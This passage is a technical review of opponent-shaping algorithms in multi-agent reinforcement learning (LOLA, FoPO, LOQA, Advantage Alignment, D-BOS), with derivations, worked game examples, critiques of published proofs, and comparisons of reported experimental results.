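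This weakens the criticism that LOLA is short-sighted. Looking further ahead helps against a naive learner, but between two shaping agents it can remove what makes them cooperate. FoPO also looks only one update ahead from the counterpart's actual parameters, so a longer horizon would not necessarily improve it in self-play. However, the evidence comes from a single game with exact gradients, and the mechanism relies on reciprocity, most of which FoPO's correction leaves out.

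### What the long view costs

Learning from whole trials takes a lot of play. With Meulemans and colleagues' settings for the simpler prisoner's dilemma experiment, one training run covers 384,000 trials, each with its own naive learner, and about 1.2 billion rounds. Recorded dialogues like FoPO's would be of little use for a trial, because the counterpart has to produce new dialogues after every update. Garcia Segura and colleagues applied the trial structure to language models, but with single-token actions.

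*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the data needed by a simplified, table-based version of M-FOS. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of states and actions in the underlying game. In one-round matching pennies, each extra past game the agent remembers multiplies the bound by 16, and simulation results roughly matched this. The bound probably overstates how much data M-FOS itself needs, because a neural network can generalise between similar situations and a table cannot. Still, the version that takes both agents' policies as input was too large to fit in memory even for matching pennies.

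Differentiating through the update can be the better choice when agent 1 has an accurate model of its counterpart. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that LOLA-DiCE then gets more detailed gradient information than returns alone provide. If the model is inaccurate, that detail can do harm, and they expect COALA-PG to have the advantage.

The behaviour of shaping agents also depends on the learners they trained against. In a tournament by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS and Shaper had the lowest self-play scores in Chicken. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because both had trained only against naive learners and mainly learned to exploit them. A reconstruction of COALA-PG came last of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma, but it had also trained only against naive learners, and Meulemans and colleagues predict from their own analysis that such agents will learn extortion rather than cooperation.

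Another limitation is that agent 1 must restart its counterpart's learning thousands of times. This is easy with simulated learners, but a real counterpart that someone else is training learns only once. The restarts also give agent 1 a large advantage. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train COALA-PG against LOLA because COALA-PG would have seen many complete LOLA training runs, while the LOLA agents would never have seen COALA-PG update. The researchers expect that COALA-PG would have extorted the LOLA agents.

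Weis, Meulemans and colleagues have since argued that agents need not be divided into naive learners and slower shaping agents, because a sequence model that adapts to the other agent within an episode can play both roles.

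## The case for working through the counterpart's values and advantages

A fourth group of methods assumes only that the counterpart chooses an action more often the more that action is worth to it. Agent 1's behaviour affects what agent 2's actions are worth. If agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation, agent 2 earns more by cooperating and should come to do it more often, whatever learning rule it uses. These methods don't need the thousands of fresh counterparts required to learn from returns over many updates, or the model of the counterpart's learning required to differentiate through an update.

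### A counterpart that acts on its values

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, built the first method of this kind, Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. Let $Q_2(s, b)$ be the return agent 2 can expect after taking action $b$ in state $s$. LOQA models agent 2's policy as a softmax over these values:

$$\hat\pi_2(b \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_2(s, b)}{\sum_{b'} \exp Q_2(s, b')}.$$

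Suppose defecting is worth 2 to agent 2 and cooperating is worth 1. Under the model, agent 2 then cooperates with probability 0.27. If agent 1 becomes more reciprocal and this raises the value of cooperating to 3, the probability rises to 0.73.

Since $Q_2$ depends on what agent 1 does later in the game, $\hat\pi_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, and agent 1's policy gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla_1 V_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_{1,t}\big(\nabla_1 \log \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla_1 \log \hat\pi_2(b_t \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

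Here $A_{1,t}$ is agent 1's advantage at step $t$, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two agents' actions. The first term is the ordinary one. The second term changes agent 1's later behaviour so that counterpart moves that helped agent 1 give the counterpart a higher return, which makes those moves more likely.

In a sampled game, the program estimates the value of the action agent 2 took from agent 2's remaining rewards, and uses a critic to estimate the values of the actions agent 2 did not take. The DiCE factor makes those rewards differentiable with respect to agent 1's later actions. Aghajohari and colleagues found plain estimates too noisy and used the Loaded DiCE version. Their method never simulates or differentiates a learning step, but agent 1 needs access to agent 2's rewards.

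In the Coin Game on a 3-by-3 grid, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, where full cooperation gives 0.35. Against an agent that always defects they got −0.05, close to POLA's −0.03. LOQA trained in two hours and POLA in eight. Aghajohari and colleagues then enlarged the grid, which makes retaliation harder to discover because it takes more moves. They tested whether each run's agents met a threshold for both cooperating with each other and resisting a defector. All three LOQA runs passed on grids up to 6 by 6, and two of three passed at 7 by 7. No POLA or M-FOS run passed on any grid larger than 3 by 3. The comparison somewhat favours LOQA, which got a larger batch while POLA and M-FOS kept their published settings throughout.

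LOQA cannot shape a counterpart whose choices don't follow its action values. It also needs a finite list of actions, because the softmax sums over all of them.

### From values to a product of advantages

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reduces LOQA's second term to a multiplication. It assumes that each agent learns to maximise its own return, and that each acts with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly values determine choices. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with FoPO's KL coefficient.) The log-probability of agent 2's action is then

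$$\log \hat\pi_2(b_t \mid s_t) = \beta Q_2(s_t, b_t) - \log Z(s_t),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z$ depends only on the state, and agent 1's advantages average zero in every state, so dropping it does not change the expected gradient. That leaves

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{1,t}\, \nabla_1 Q_2(s_t, b_t)\right].$$

The value $Q_2(s_t, b_t)$ is agent 2's immediate reward plus $\gamma V_2(s_{t+1})$. The derivation ignores the effect of agent 1's simultaneous move on the immediate reward and differentiates only $V_2$. The policy gradient theorem works for anyone's return, so the effect of agent 1's later actions on agent 2's value is

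$$\nabla_1 V_2(s_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k > t} \gamma^{k-t-1} A_{2,k}\, \nabla_1 \log \pi_1(a_k \mid s_k)\right].$$

Substituting this and collecting everything that multiplies the same action of agent 1 gives

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(\sum_{k<t} A_{1,k}\Big) A_{2,t}\, \nabla_1 \log \pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The published formula discounts differently. Its exponents change between the last line of the derivation and the final result, and neither version matches the calculation above. In the published form, agent 1 runs an ordinary policy gradient, or PPO, with its advantage replaced by

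$$A^*_t = A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma \Big(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_{1,k}\Big) A_{2,t}.$$

The bracket measures how well the game has gone for agent 1 so far, and $A_{2,t}$ measures how good the current step is for agent 2. The sign of their product determines whether the correction makes agent 1's current action more or less likely.

| Agent 1's past advantages | Counterpart's present advantage | Agent 1's action becomes | Effect |
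|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | more likely | returns a favour |
| positive | negative | less likely | avoids hurting a helpful counterpart |
| negative | positive | less likely | withholds a benefit |
| negative | negative | more likely | retaliates |

In an example game of three steps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the counterpart gives up some of its own reward at step 0 to do agent 1 a favour. Agent 1 returns the favour at step 1, then takes something from the counterpart at step 2.

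| Step | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | Discounted past | Correction | $A^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | +2 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 1.8 × 2 = 3.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | 0.81 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.72 × (−2) = −1.30 | −0.30 |

An ordinary learner would return fewer favours and take more. With the correction, agent 1 learns the opposite on both counts.

The discounting matters here. The experiments used an undiscounted sum of past advantages, weighted by $1/(1+t)$, because it worked better in practice. With that weighting, the correction at step 2 is only −0.67, which is too small to stop agent 1 from learning to take.

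### What the theorems establish

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* proves that, under the softmax assumption, LOQA's extra term is the same sum of products, except that each past advantage is multiplied by $1 - \hat\pi_2(b_k \mid s_k)$. LOQA therefore gives little weight to counterpart moves that were nearly certain. The factor arises because LOQA differentiates only the value of the action taken.

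The paper also has a theorem that LOLA performs advantage alignment if the gradients $\nabla_2 \log \pi_2(b \mid s)$ for all states and actions form an orthonormal basis. I don't think the proof works.

The proof starts from the anticipation term, $(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1)\,\nabla_2 V_2$, which the original LOLA omits. It then rearranges a product of two sums using an identity that loses terms. For example, it drops $x_1 y_1$ from $(x_0 + x_1)(y_0 + y_1)$. No policy can meet the condition exactly, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, which makes the gradients in that state linearly dependent.

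The underlying idea survives if one starts from the shaping term and keeps every product. Foerster and colleagues' estimator multiplies each log-probability gradient of agent 1 by each one of agent 2, and weights the pair by agent 2's rewards from the later of the two moves onwards. Under the same idealised condition, multiplying by $\nabla_2 V_1$ turns each of agent 2's gradients into agent 1's advantage at that step. The weight on agent 1's action at step $t$ is then

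$$\underbrace{\gamma^t \Big(\sum_{k<t} w_k A_{1,k}\Big) A_{2,t}}_{\text{counterpart moved first}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^k w_k A_{1,k} A_{2,k}}_{\text{agent 1 moved first, or both together}},$$

where $w_k$ reflects how often the situation at step $k$ comes up. The first part is Advantage Alignment's product, with the undiscounted past that the derivation above also gives. So LOLA does contain advantage alignment, along with a second group of products that Advantage Alignment leaves out.

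According to a further theorem, Advantage Alignment preserves Nash equilibria, which would avoid the arrogance that Letcher and colleagues found in LOLA. The theorem holds when both players act deterministically, since every advantage along the path of play is then zero. The proof is not enough for mixed equilibria, because it relies on each player being indifferent between its own actions, whereas $A_{2,t}$ also depends on agent 1's action. Suppose both drivers in repeated Chicken randomise at the equilibrium rate in every round. Agent 2 still gains whenever agent 1 swerves, so after a round in which agent 2 swerved, the correction pushes agent 1 towards swerving and away from the equilibrium.

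Permanent mutual defection is a deterministic equilibrium, so the correction vanishes there too. Advantage Alignment has to steer the agents away from defection before they settle into it.

### How the product differs from FoPO's

FoPO's correction also contains a product of the two agents' advantages, but it pairs agent 1's reply at turn $t$ with the counterpart's answer at turn $t+1$, so it includes only a small part of the cases in which agent 1 moves first. Advantage Alignment covers the cases in which the counterpart moved first, including moves as early as the start of the game. The two methods thus keep nearly complementary parts of LOLA's shaping term. FoPO can learn to set up a useful answer from the counterpart, while Advantage Alignment can learn to reward or punish the counterpart's earlier moves.

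Wang and colleagues scale the product by the squared length of the counterpart's gradient, while Advantage Alignment scales it by the constant $\beta$ and doesn't use the counterpart's parameters. It adds one number to each advantage and needs no extra backward pass through the policy, but it needs advantage estimates for both agents.

Both methods compute their products within a single game and then average them. Advantage Alignment first sums agent 1's advantages over all earlier steps, so one lucky or badly estimated step affects every later correction in that game. The sum is informative only if the critics' estimates distinguish good moves from bad ones within a game. In FoPO's dialogues, each reply gets a scaled-down copy of the final reward, so all of an agent's replies in one dialogue get rewards of the same sign. Without an added critic, these rewards would give Advantage Alignment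 little information about which replies were good.

### Experiments with Advantage Alignment

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that remembered the whole game learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, averaged over ten runs. In the Coin Game, they did about as well as LOQA agents. However, attempts in 2026 to reproduce the results of both methods failed.

Advantage Alignment also works with continuous actions because it doesn't sum over actions. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* tests this in a negotiation game where two agents bid between 0 and 5 for each item. An agent that values an item at $v$ and bids $p$ against a bid of $p'$ earns $pv / \max(5, p + p')$. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. With one item of each kind, two agents that bid 5 on both items earn 3.0 each. If each bids 5 on its favourite and 1 on the other item, they earn 4.33 each. If one of them then switches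 to bidding 5 on both, it earns 4.67 and its counterpart earns 2.67, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Ordinary PPO agents learned to bid high on everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards cooperated, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid high. Training was unstable, so the reported agents come from the best checkpoint instead of the last one.

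The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents see only part of a map and share six apple bushes. Eaten apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63 per agent, on a scale where random play scores 0. No baseline scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't measure typical performance.

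The weight $\beta$ changed what the agents learned. At $\beta = 0.5$, the agents in most runs ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, they guarded a bush and harvested it with some restraint, which gave the best score. At 2, they rotated between bushes and earned the most as a group, but greedy agents could exploit them.

### An investment game

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Each company pays for its own mitigation, which protects all of them. With more than two agents, the formula multiplies an agent's past advantages by the sum of the other agents' present advantages.

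The standard simulation was barely a dilemma. Even when investors cared almost only about companies' environmental scores, total wealth and mitigation stayed about the same. Duque and colleagues proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma exists only within a certain range of mitigation effectiveness. They then multiplied the effectiveness by 70 in the full simulation. The original value was calibrated to climate scenarios, so results at 70 times that value are better evidence about the algorithm than about climate policy.

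In the modified game, Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth while spending the least on mitigation. They still brought the final climate risk to 0.48, the lowest value the simulation allows, because they spent mainly when risk was peaking. They also kept finding the best outcome as the number of agents grew, whereas PPO agents trained on summed rewards failed to find it with more than two companies and two investors.

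Part of this advantage may come from sharing weights. The Advantage Alignment companies shared one set of weights and the investors shared another, while the PPO agents trained separately. Duque and colleagues chose this setup because sharing helped Advantage Alignment and hurt PPO. Each method was therefore tested in the setup that suited it better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shaping term.

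Their own explanation of the result raises a bigger question about influence. A critic lags behind a policy that is improving, so early in training it underestimates returns and the agent's advantages are positive on average. Let $m$ be the average of the discounted sum of past advantages. The modified advantage then contains

$$A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma m \sum_{j \neq 1} A_{j,t},$$

which rewards agent 1 for helping everyone, regardless of what they did before. If $\beta\gamma m = 1$, this is exactly training on summed rewards. As the critic catches up, $m$ falls to zero and the bias disappears. Duque and colleagues argue that this early push keeps agents out of mutual defection, where the correction would vanish.

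Some of the cooperation may come from temporary altruism caused by critic error, rather than from steering another agent's learning. This can't explain all of it, because training on summed rewards failed in the larger games. Subtracting $m$ from the running sum would remove the bias and leave the reciprocity, but the study does not include that test.

### Reciprocity as a reward

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, put a similar product into the reward. Their agent, Reciprocator, keeps a running balance of how much the counterpart's actions have changed its expected return, minus how much its own actions have changed the counterpart's. Its extra reward is this balance times the effect of its current action on the counterpart, so repaying a favour or an injury also moves the balance back toward zero. In the prisoner's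 dilemma, Reciprocator earned −1.03 per round against a naive learner, which earned −1.06. M-FOS exploited it only slightly, earning −0.98 to Reciprocator's −1.06. The drawback is that the extra term rewards reciprocation for its own sake, and Zhou and colleagues had to choose its weight relative to the real reward by hand.

### Steering through beliefs

In games with hidden roles, what an action is worth to the counterpart depends on who it thinks it is dealing with. Sane and colleagues therefore differentiate through the counterpart's beliefs. Their method, Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping (D-BOS), gives each observer a probability for every role $z$ that agent 1 might have. After agent 1 acts, the observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which D-BOS writes as

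$$\mathbf{b}_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\boldsymbol\ell_t + \log \mathbf{b}_t), \qquad \ell_t^z = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, z),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation on which the observer thinks agent 1 acted. If an observer gives even odds that agent 1 is a spy, and spies take the observed action twice as often as others, its belief rises to two thirds. A critic learns how much each set of beliefs is worth to agent 1, and the program differentiates that value through $k$ successive updates. Agent 1 learns to hide its role or reveal it, depending on which pays. This influence acts within a game, while the other methods aim at what the counterpart will do after it has learned.

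Agent 1 must estimate what observers see, and its errors add up. Sane and colleagues prove that if each estimated log-likelihood is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the total error in the beliefs after $k$ steps is at most $2k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and five steps, the bound is 1, half of the largest possible error. Their bound on the gradient error has a term that grows with $k^2$, and it also grows as the inverse square of the smallest belief. Looking further ahead is therefore riskier, especially once an observer is nearly certain.

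D-BOS was tested in three games. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage a team of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, one agent hunts a general whom others are trying to save. The third is a Coin Game with one shaping agent and three observers. The table gives means and standard errors.

| Method | Rescue-the-General (win rate) | Avalon (win rate) | Coin Game (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.343 ± 0.032 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
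| D-BOS, $k=1$ | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, $k=3$ | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, $k=5$ | 0.066 ± 0.016 | 0.413 ± 0.039 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$, separate estimate for each observer | not tested | 0.557 ± 0.048 | not tested |
| D-BOS, $k=3$, separate estimate for each observer | not tested | 0.507 ± 0.012 | not tested |

Only the last two results in Avalon, 0.557 and 0.507, are clearly better than PPO's. Both come from the version that predicts what each observer sees, which makes sense in a game where a spy must deceive some players and coordinate with another. Most of the other differences are small compared with their errors. The drop at $k=5$ in Rescue-the-General fits the bound, but in the Coin Game $k=5$ had the best average.

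Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with Advantage Alignment, which they considered too computationally demanding in visually complex games. That view is hard to reconcile with Commons Harvest, where Advantage Alignment trained from raw pixels in 24 hours on a single graphics card. They also tested their agents only against opponents from the same training run, so it is unknown whether the learned deception would work against other opponents.

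## How much accuracy truncation and sampling give up

D-BOS goes wrong when agent 1 misjudges what its counterpart believes. FoPO's errors come from dropping the anticipation term from the gradient of the one-step objective and estimating the rest from small batches of recorded dialogues. These errors are separate, so more data would reduce the sampling error but leave the truncation error in place. In small games, one can calculate both.

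### Games where truncation only halves the correction

The equality of the shaping and anticipation terms in purely cooperative and purely competitive games extends to any game where one agent's return is a fixed multiple of the other's, plus a constant. If $V_2 = cV_1 + d$, then $\nabla_2 V_2 = c\nabla_2 V_1$ and $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2 = c\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1$. The shaping term therefore becomes

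$$\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2)\,\nabla_2 V_1 = \eta c\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1)\,\nabla_2 V_1 = \eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_1)\,\nabla_2 V_2,$$

which is the anticipation term. With exact gradients and separate parameters for each agent, the truncated rule with foresight weight $2\eta$ takes exactly the same step as the full rule with weight $\eta$. Wang and colleagues chose $\eta$ by trying several values, so their search could have made up for a missing factor of two.

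Halving the correction affects how fast learning converges. In the matching-pennies game with $V_1 = uv$ and $V_2 = -uv$, if both agents use $\alpha$ as their step size and their look-ahead rate, each round of learning multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by a fixed factor.

| Rule | Factor | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | $1 + \alpha^2$ | 1.25 | 1.81 |
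| Truncated | $1 - \alpha^2 + \alpha^4$ | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Full LOLA | $1 - 3\alpha^2 + 4\alpha^4$ | 0.50 | 1.19 |

The truncated rule is slower at moderate step sizes, but it still converges at a step size of 0.9, where the full rule overshoots and diverges. It has the same factor as LookAhead because the shaping term has the same effect here as the anticipation term. Letcher and colleagues are right that the anticipation term stabilises learning in this game, but an agent that keeps the shaping term doesn't need it. The original LOLA experiments, which used the truncated rule, are consistent with this. In repeated matching pennies with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents played the equilibrium strategy 98.8% of the time by the end of training, and naive learners never did.

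FoPO's training games belong to these two simple classes, because players share a reward in Cooperative RSA and have opposite rewards in Competitive Taboo. Three features of the training could still break the equality.

Reward decay does not break the equality, which requires only a constant ratio between the two players' rewards. The defender speaks last in Taboo, so each of the attacker's replies and the defender's answer to it are equally far from their players' final moves. Their rewards have the same size and opposite signs, so the ratio is −1. When the defender is agent 1, the attacker's next reply is one step closer to the end, so its reward is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large and the ratio is −1.25. The ratios are also constant in Cooperative RSA, but positive.

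Clipping can break the equality, because PPO clips each agent's objective according to that agent's own likelihood ratio. If one agent's ratio has left the clipping range and the other's has not, only one of the two objectives becomes constant, and they are no longer proportional. This cannot happen in the first step on a batch, because every ratio then equals one.

When the agents share weights, the counterpart's step also moves agent 1, so the exact one-step objective would be $V_1(\theta + \Delta\theta, \theta + \Delta\theta)$. Its gradient contains terms that neither the truncated nor the full rule includes. Truncation still halves the correction, but the full rule is no longer exact.

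### Games where the two terms differ

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows what truncation changes when interests partly conflict. In a single round, what agent 2 gains by cooperating does not depend on agent 1's choice. The mixed second derivatives are zero and both corrections vanish, so the game has to repeat. Suppose the counterpart cooperates at a rate $y$, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 returns a cooperative move with probability $k$ and otherwise defects, so it cooperates at the rate $ky$. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the payoffs per round are

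$$V_1 = 2y - ky, \qquad V_2 = 2ky - y.$$

Agent 1 adjusts $k$ and the counterpart adjusts $y$. The counterpart's next step is $\eta(2k - 1)$, which is positive when $k$ exceeds one half. For $k = 0.8$, $y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.3$, agent 1's gradient has these parts:

| Term | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Own-gradient | $-y$ | −0.50 |
| Shaping | $2\eta(2 - k)$ | +0.72 |
| Anticipation | $-\eta(2k - 1)$ | −0.18 |

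The shaping term pushes towards more reciprocity because reciprocity teaches the counterpart to cooperate. The anticipation term pushes towards less here because a counterpart that cooperates more often collects more returned favours, and agent 1 loses a point on each. The truncated rule leaves out this extra loss and gives +0.22, while the full rule gives +0.04. If $y$ stayed at 0.5, the full rule would stop raising $k$ at 0.83, but the truncated rule would continue to 1.

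LookAhead has no shaping term, so its gradient is $-(y + \eta(2k-1))$, the negative of the predicted rate at which the counterpart cooperates. Whenever that rate is above zero, LookAhead learns to reciprocate less. A better prediction doesn't help, because the agent takes the counterpart's behaviour as given.

Letcher and colleagues saw this difference in the full repeated game, with exact gradients and a discount factor of 0.96. They trained each method 300 times from random starting policies that cooperated about half the time. Full LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, and their average loss was close to 1 per round (a return of about −1). LookAhead agents mostly defected, as did naive learners and agents trained with two other methods designed for stability.

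The truncated version had done about as well in earlier tests by Foerster and colleagues, who also used exact gradients and the same discount factor. Its agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. Because those experiments were separate, they can't be used to measure small differences between the truncated and full rules. But they show that the shaping term is enough to produce cooperation in this game without the anticipation term, and that the anticipation term is not enough without it. This is good evidence that Wang and colleagues kept the right term.

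The tandem game supports truncation in a different way. Two cyclists sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and push with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative force means pedalling backwards. They move smoothly when the forces cancel, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y,$$

and lower is better. Let $s = x + y$. Each player's own loss gradient is $2(s-1)$, so naive learners stop at $s = 1$. With a look-ahead rate $\alpha$, the shaping term adds $-4\alpha s$ to the loss gradient and the anticipation term adds $-4\alpha(s-1)$. Setting the total to zero gives the point where each rule stops. Letcher and colleagues derived this point for full LOLA, and the same formulas give it for the truncated rule, which they did not test.

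| Rule | Stops at | $s$ for $\alpha = 0.1$ | Average loss per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | $s = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| LookAhead | $s = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated | $s = 1/(1 - 2\alpha)$ | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Full LOLA | $s = (1 - 2\alpha)/(1 - 4\alpha)$ | 1.33 | 0.44 |

The average loss is $s(s-1)$. Both players always take the same step, so any initial difference between $x$ and $y$ persists and determines which player does better. In 300 training runs at this look-ahead rate, LOLA's losses averaged 4/9 (about 0.44), as expected.

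So both versions of LOLA are arrogant in this game, and the full version is worse. The shaping term makes each cyclist push forwards to force the other to ease off. Once $s$ is above 1, the anticipation term makes each cyclist push even harder, because each wrongly predicts that the other is about to back down, which would reduce the penalty for pushing forwards.

The gap between the two rules depends heavily on the look-ahead rate $\alpha$. For small $\alpha$, both stop near $1 + 2\alpha$, about $4\alpha^2$ apart. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the truncated rule stops at 1.67 with an average loss of 1.11, while the full rule stops at 3 with a loss of 6. The full rule has no stable stopping point once $\alpha$ reaches 0.25, and the truncated rule has none once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5.

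Truncation therefore doesn't cause LOLA's instability in these examples. Letcher and colleagues needed the anticipation term because SOS sometimes reduces the shaping term almost to zero, and the rest of the update must then converge without it. FoPO keeps its shaping term at a constant weight, so restoring the anticipation term alone would not give it the guarantees of SOS.

### Estimating influence from sampled games

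The calculations so far assume exact derivatives. With sampled games, agent 1 must estimate the mixed second derivative $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$, and LOLA does this without differentiating any gradient. Foerster and colleagues omit the derivation, but it is short. Let $\tau$ be the record of a game and $R_2(\tau)$ the counterpart's return in it. The probability of the record is a product of three factors,

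$$P(\tau) = C(\tau)\,\pi_1(\tau)\,\pi_2(\tau),$$

where $C$ covers chance events in the game and the other two cover each agent's choices. Only $\pi_1$ depends on $\theta_1$ and only $\pi_2$ depends on $\theta_2$. Differentiating with respect to both, and using $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, gives

$$\nabla_1\nabla_2 P(\tau) = P(\tau)\,\nabla_1 \log \pi_1(\tau)\,\big(\nabla_2 \log \pi_2(\tau)\big)^{\top}.$$

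Multiplying by $R_2(\tau)$ and adding up over all records yields

$$\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[R_2(\tau)\,\nabla_1 \log \pi_1(\tau)\,\big(\nabla_2 \log \pi_2(\tau)\big)^{\top}\Big].$$

The average of this product over many games is exactly the mixed derivative. The longer formula used earlier to compare LOLA with FoPO credits each reward only to moves made up to that point, so it has the same average but less noise.

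Computing the shaping term takes one more multiplication, by $\nabla_2 V_1$, which is also an average over games. The shaping term is therefore a product of two averages, which in general differs from the average of the products.

Matching pennies, in which agent 1 wins a point if the coins match, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose agent 1 plays heads with probability 0.8 and the counterpart with probability 0.5, and each probability is the sigmoid of one parameter. The derivative of the log-probability of an agent's move with respect to its parameter is one minus its probability of heads if it plays heads, and minus its probability of heads if it plays tails. A single game then gives one of four pairs of estimates.

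| Agent 1, counterpart | Probability | Estimate of $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$ | Estimate of $\nabla_2 V_1$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| heads, tails | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| tails, heads | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| tails, tails | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| Average | | −0.16 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both estimates are correct on average. The product of their exact values is −0.16 × 0.3 = −0.048 (before multiplying by $\eta$), which moves agent 1 towards playing heads less often. But the products from individual games average zero, so a program that multiplied the two estimates within each game would find no influence, however many games it sampled.

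This happens because one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. The two rewards multiply to −1 in every game, and the product reduces to −0.25 times agent 1's log-probability gradient, which averages to zero under any policy. More generally, the shaping term measures whether what the counterpart learns from one game will help agent 1 in others. Multiplying within a game can't measure this because it compares that game only with itself.

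The remedy is to average each factor over the batch before multiplying. With $N$ games, the expected result is then $-0.048(1 - 1/N)$. The bias toward zero is small even for 16 games, where the estimate averages −0.045. Using separate games for the two factors would remove it.

### Which product FoPO computes

It is unknown how FoPO's program combines the gradients in a batch. Wang and colleagues write the correction for one pair of replies, and their description of the program's four gradient calls is consistent with at least three ways of combining them. None of these computes the shaping term correctly.

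If the program multiplies pair by pair, it makes the error in the table. The advantages are plausibly just the decayed rewards, because there is no critic. In that case, the product of the two advantages is negative in any Taboo game with a winner. It is −1 for the attacker's last reply and −0.26 for a reply three exchanges earlier. If the counterpart's gradients are about equally long, the correction then steers the attacker towards replies that prolong the game or lead to a tie, which is unrelated to shaping what the defender learns. In Cooperative RSA, the product is the square of a shared reward between 0 and 1, so the correction mostly reinforces successful dialogues, as PPO already does.

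If the program averages each gradient over the batch and then multiplies the averages, it loses the signal in another way. One of these gradients is $\nabla r_1$, which has no advantage attached to it. At the old policy it equals the log-probability gradient, so its average tends to zero as the batch grows. In the matching-pennies example, this version gives

$$-\frac{0.096}{N}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

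on average. For 16 games that is −0.0056, about an eighth of the exact value, and more data would make it smaller still.

A third possibility is entry-by-entry multiplication, which would count only how each weight in agent 1's role affects the same weight in the counterpart's role.

A correct version would not need second derivatives either. Let $\bar g$ be the batch average of $r_1 \hat A_1 \nabla r_2$, which is the direction in which agent 1 would like the counterpart to move. The correction is then the batch average of

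$$\hat A_2\,\big(\nabla r_2^{\top} \bar g\big)\,\nabla r_1.$$

For each pair of replies, the bracket is a single number that measures how much a small step along $\bar g$ would raise the probability of the counterpart's answer. A program could compute it by moving a copy of the weights slightly along $\bar g$ and checking how the probability of each recorded answer changes, which takes one extra forward pass. Agent 1 would then make a reply more likely if the counterpart is about to learn something from that reply that serves agent 1's objective. Wang and colleagues do not describe such a step.

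If the program works in one of these three ways, the correction it adds is not a reliable estimate of forward influence. FoPO may still improve a model, since a biased correction can be useful.

### How noisy the estimates are

Even with the correct formula, estimating the derivatives from samples takes a lot of data. Foerster and colleagues trained LOLA agents with both exact and sampled derivatives, averaged the results over 50 runs, and used batches of 4,000 games for the sampled version.

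| Measure | Naive, exact | Naive, sampled | LOLA, exact | LOLA, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | 20.8% | 20.0% | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.06 | −1.17 |
| Matching pennies: equilibrium play | 0.0% | 13.2% | 98.8% | 93.2% |

With sampling, the LOLA agents' rate of tit-for-tat play in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 15 percentage points, and the spread of their rewards across runs rose from 0.19 to 0.34. These policies had only five parameters. Naive learners earned the same rewards with or without sampling, which suggests that the harm came mainly from noise in LOLA's correction.

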